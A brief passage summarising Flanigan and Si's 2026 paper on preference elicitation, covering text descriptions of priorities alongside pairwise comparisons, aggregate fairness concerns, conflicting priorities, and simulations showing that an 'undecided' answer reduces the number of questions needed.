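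Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, propose asking people to describe their priorities in text and using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons. Some priorities cannot be learned from separate comparisons. For example, someone may want an automated system not to harm one group disproportionately, but whether the harm is disproportionate depends on all of the system's decisions together.

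People may also have no clear answer because two priorities conflict, as when saving a parent means letting a thousand strangers die. Flanigan and Si ran simulations that selected questions by information gain, and found that letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. The simulated people had a known list of priorities, which a developer working with real labellers would also have to discover.
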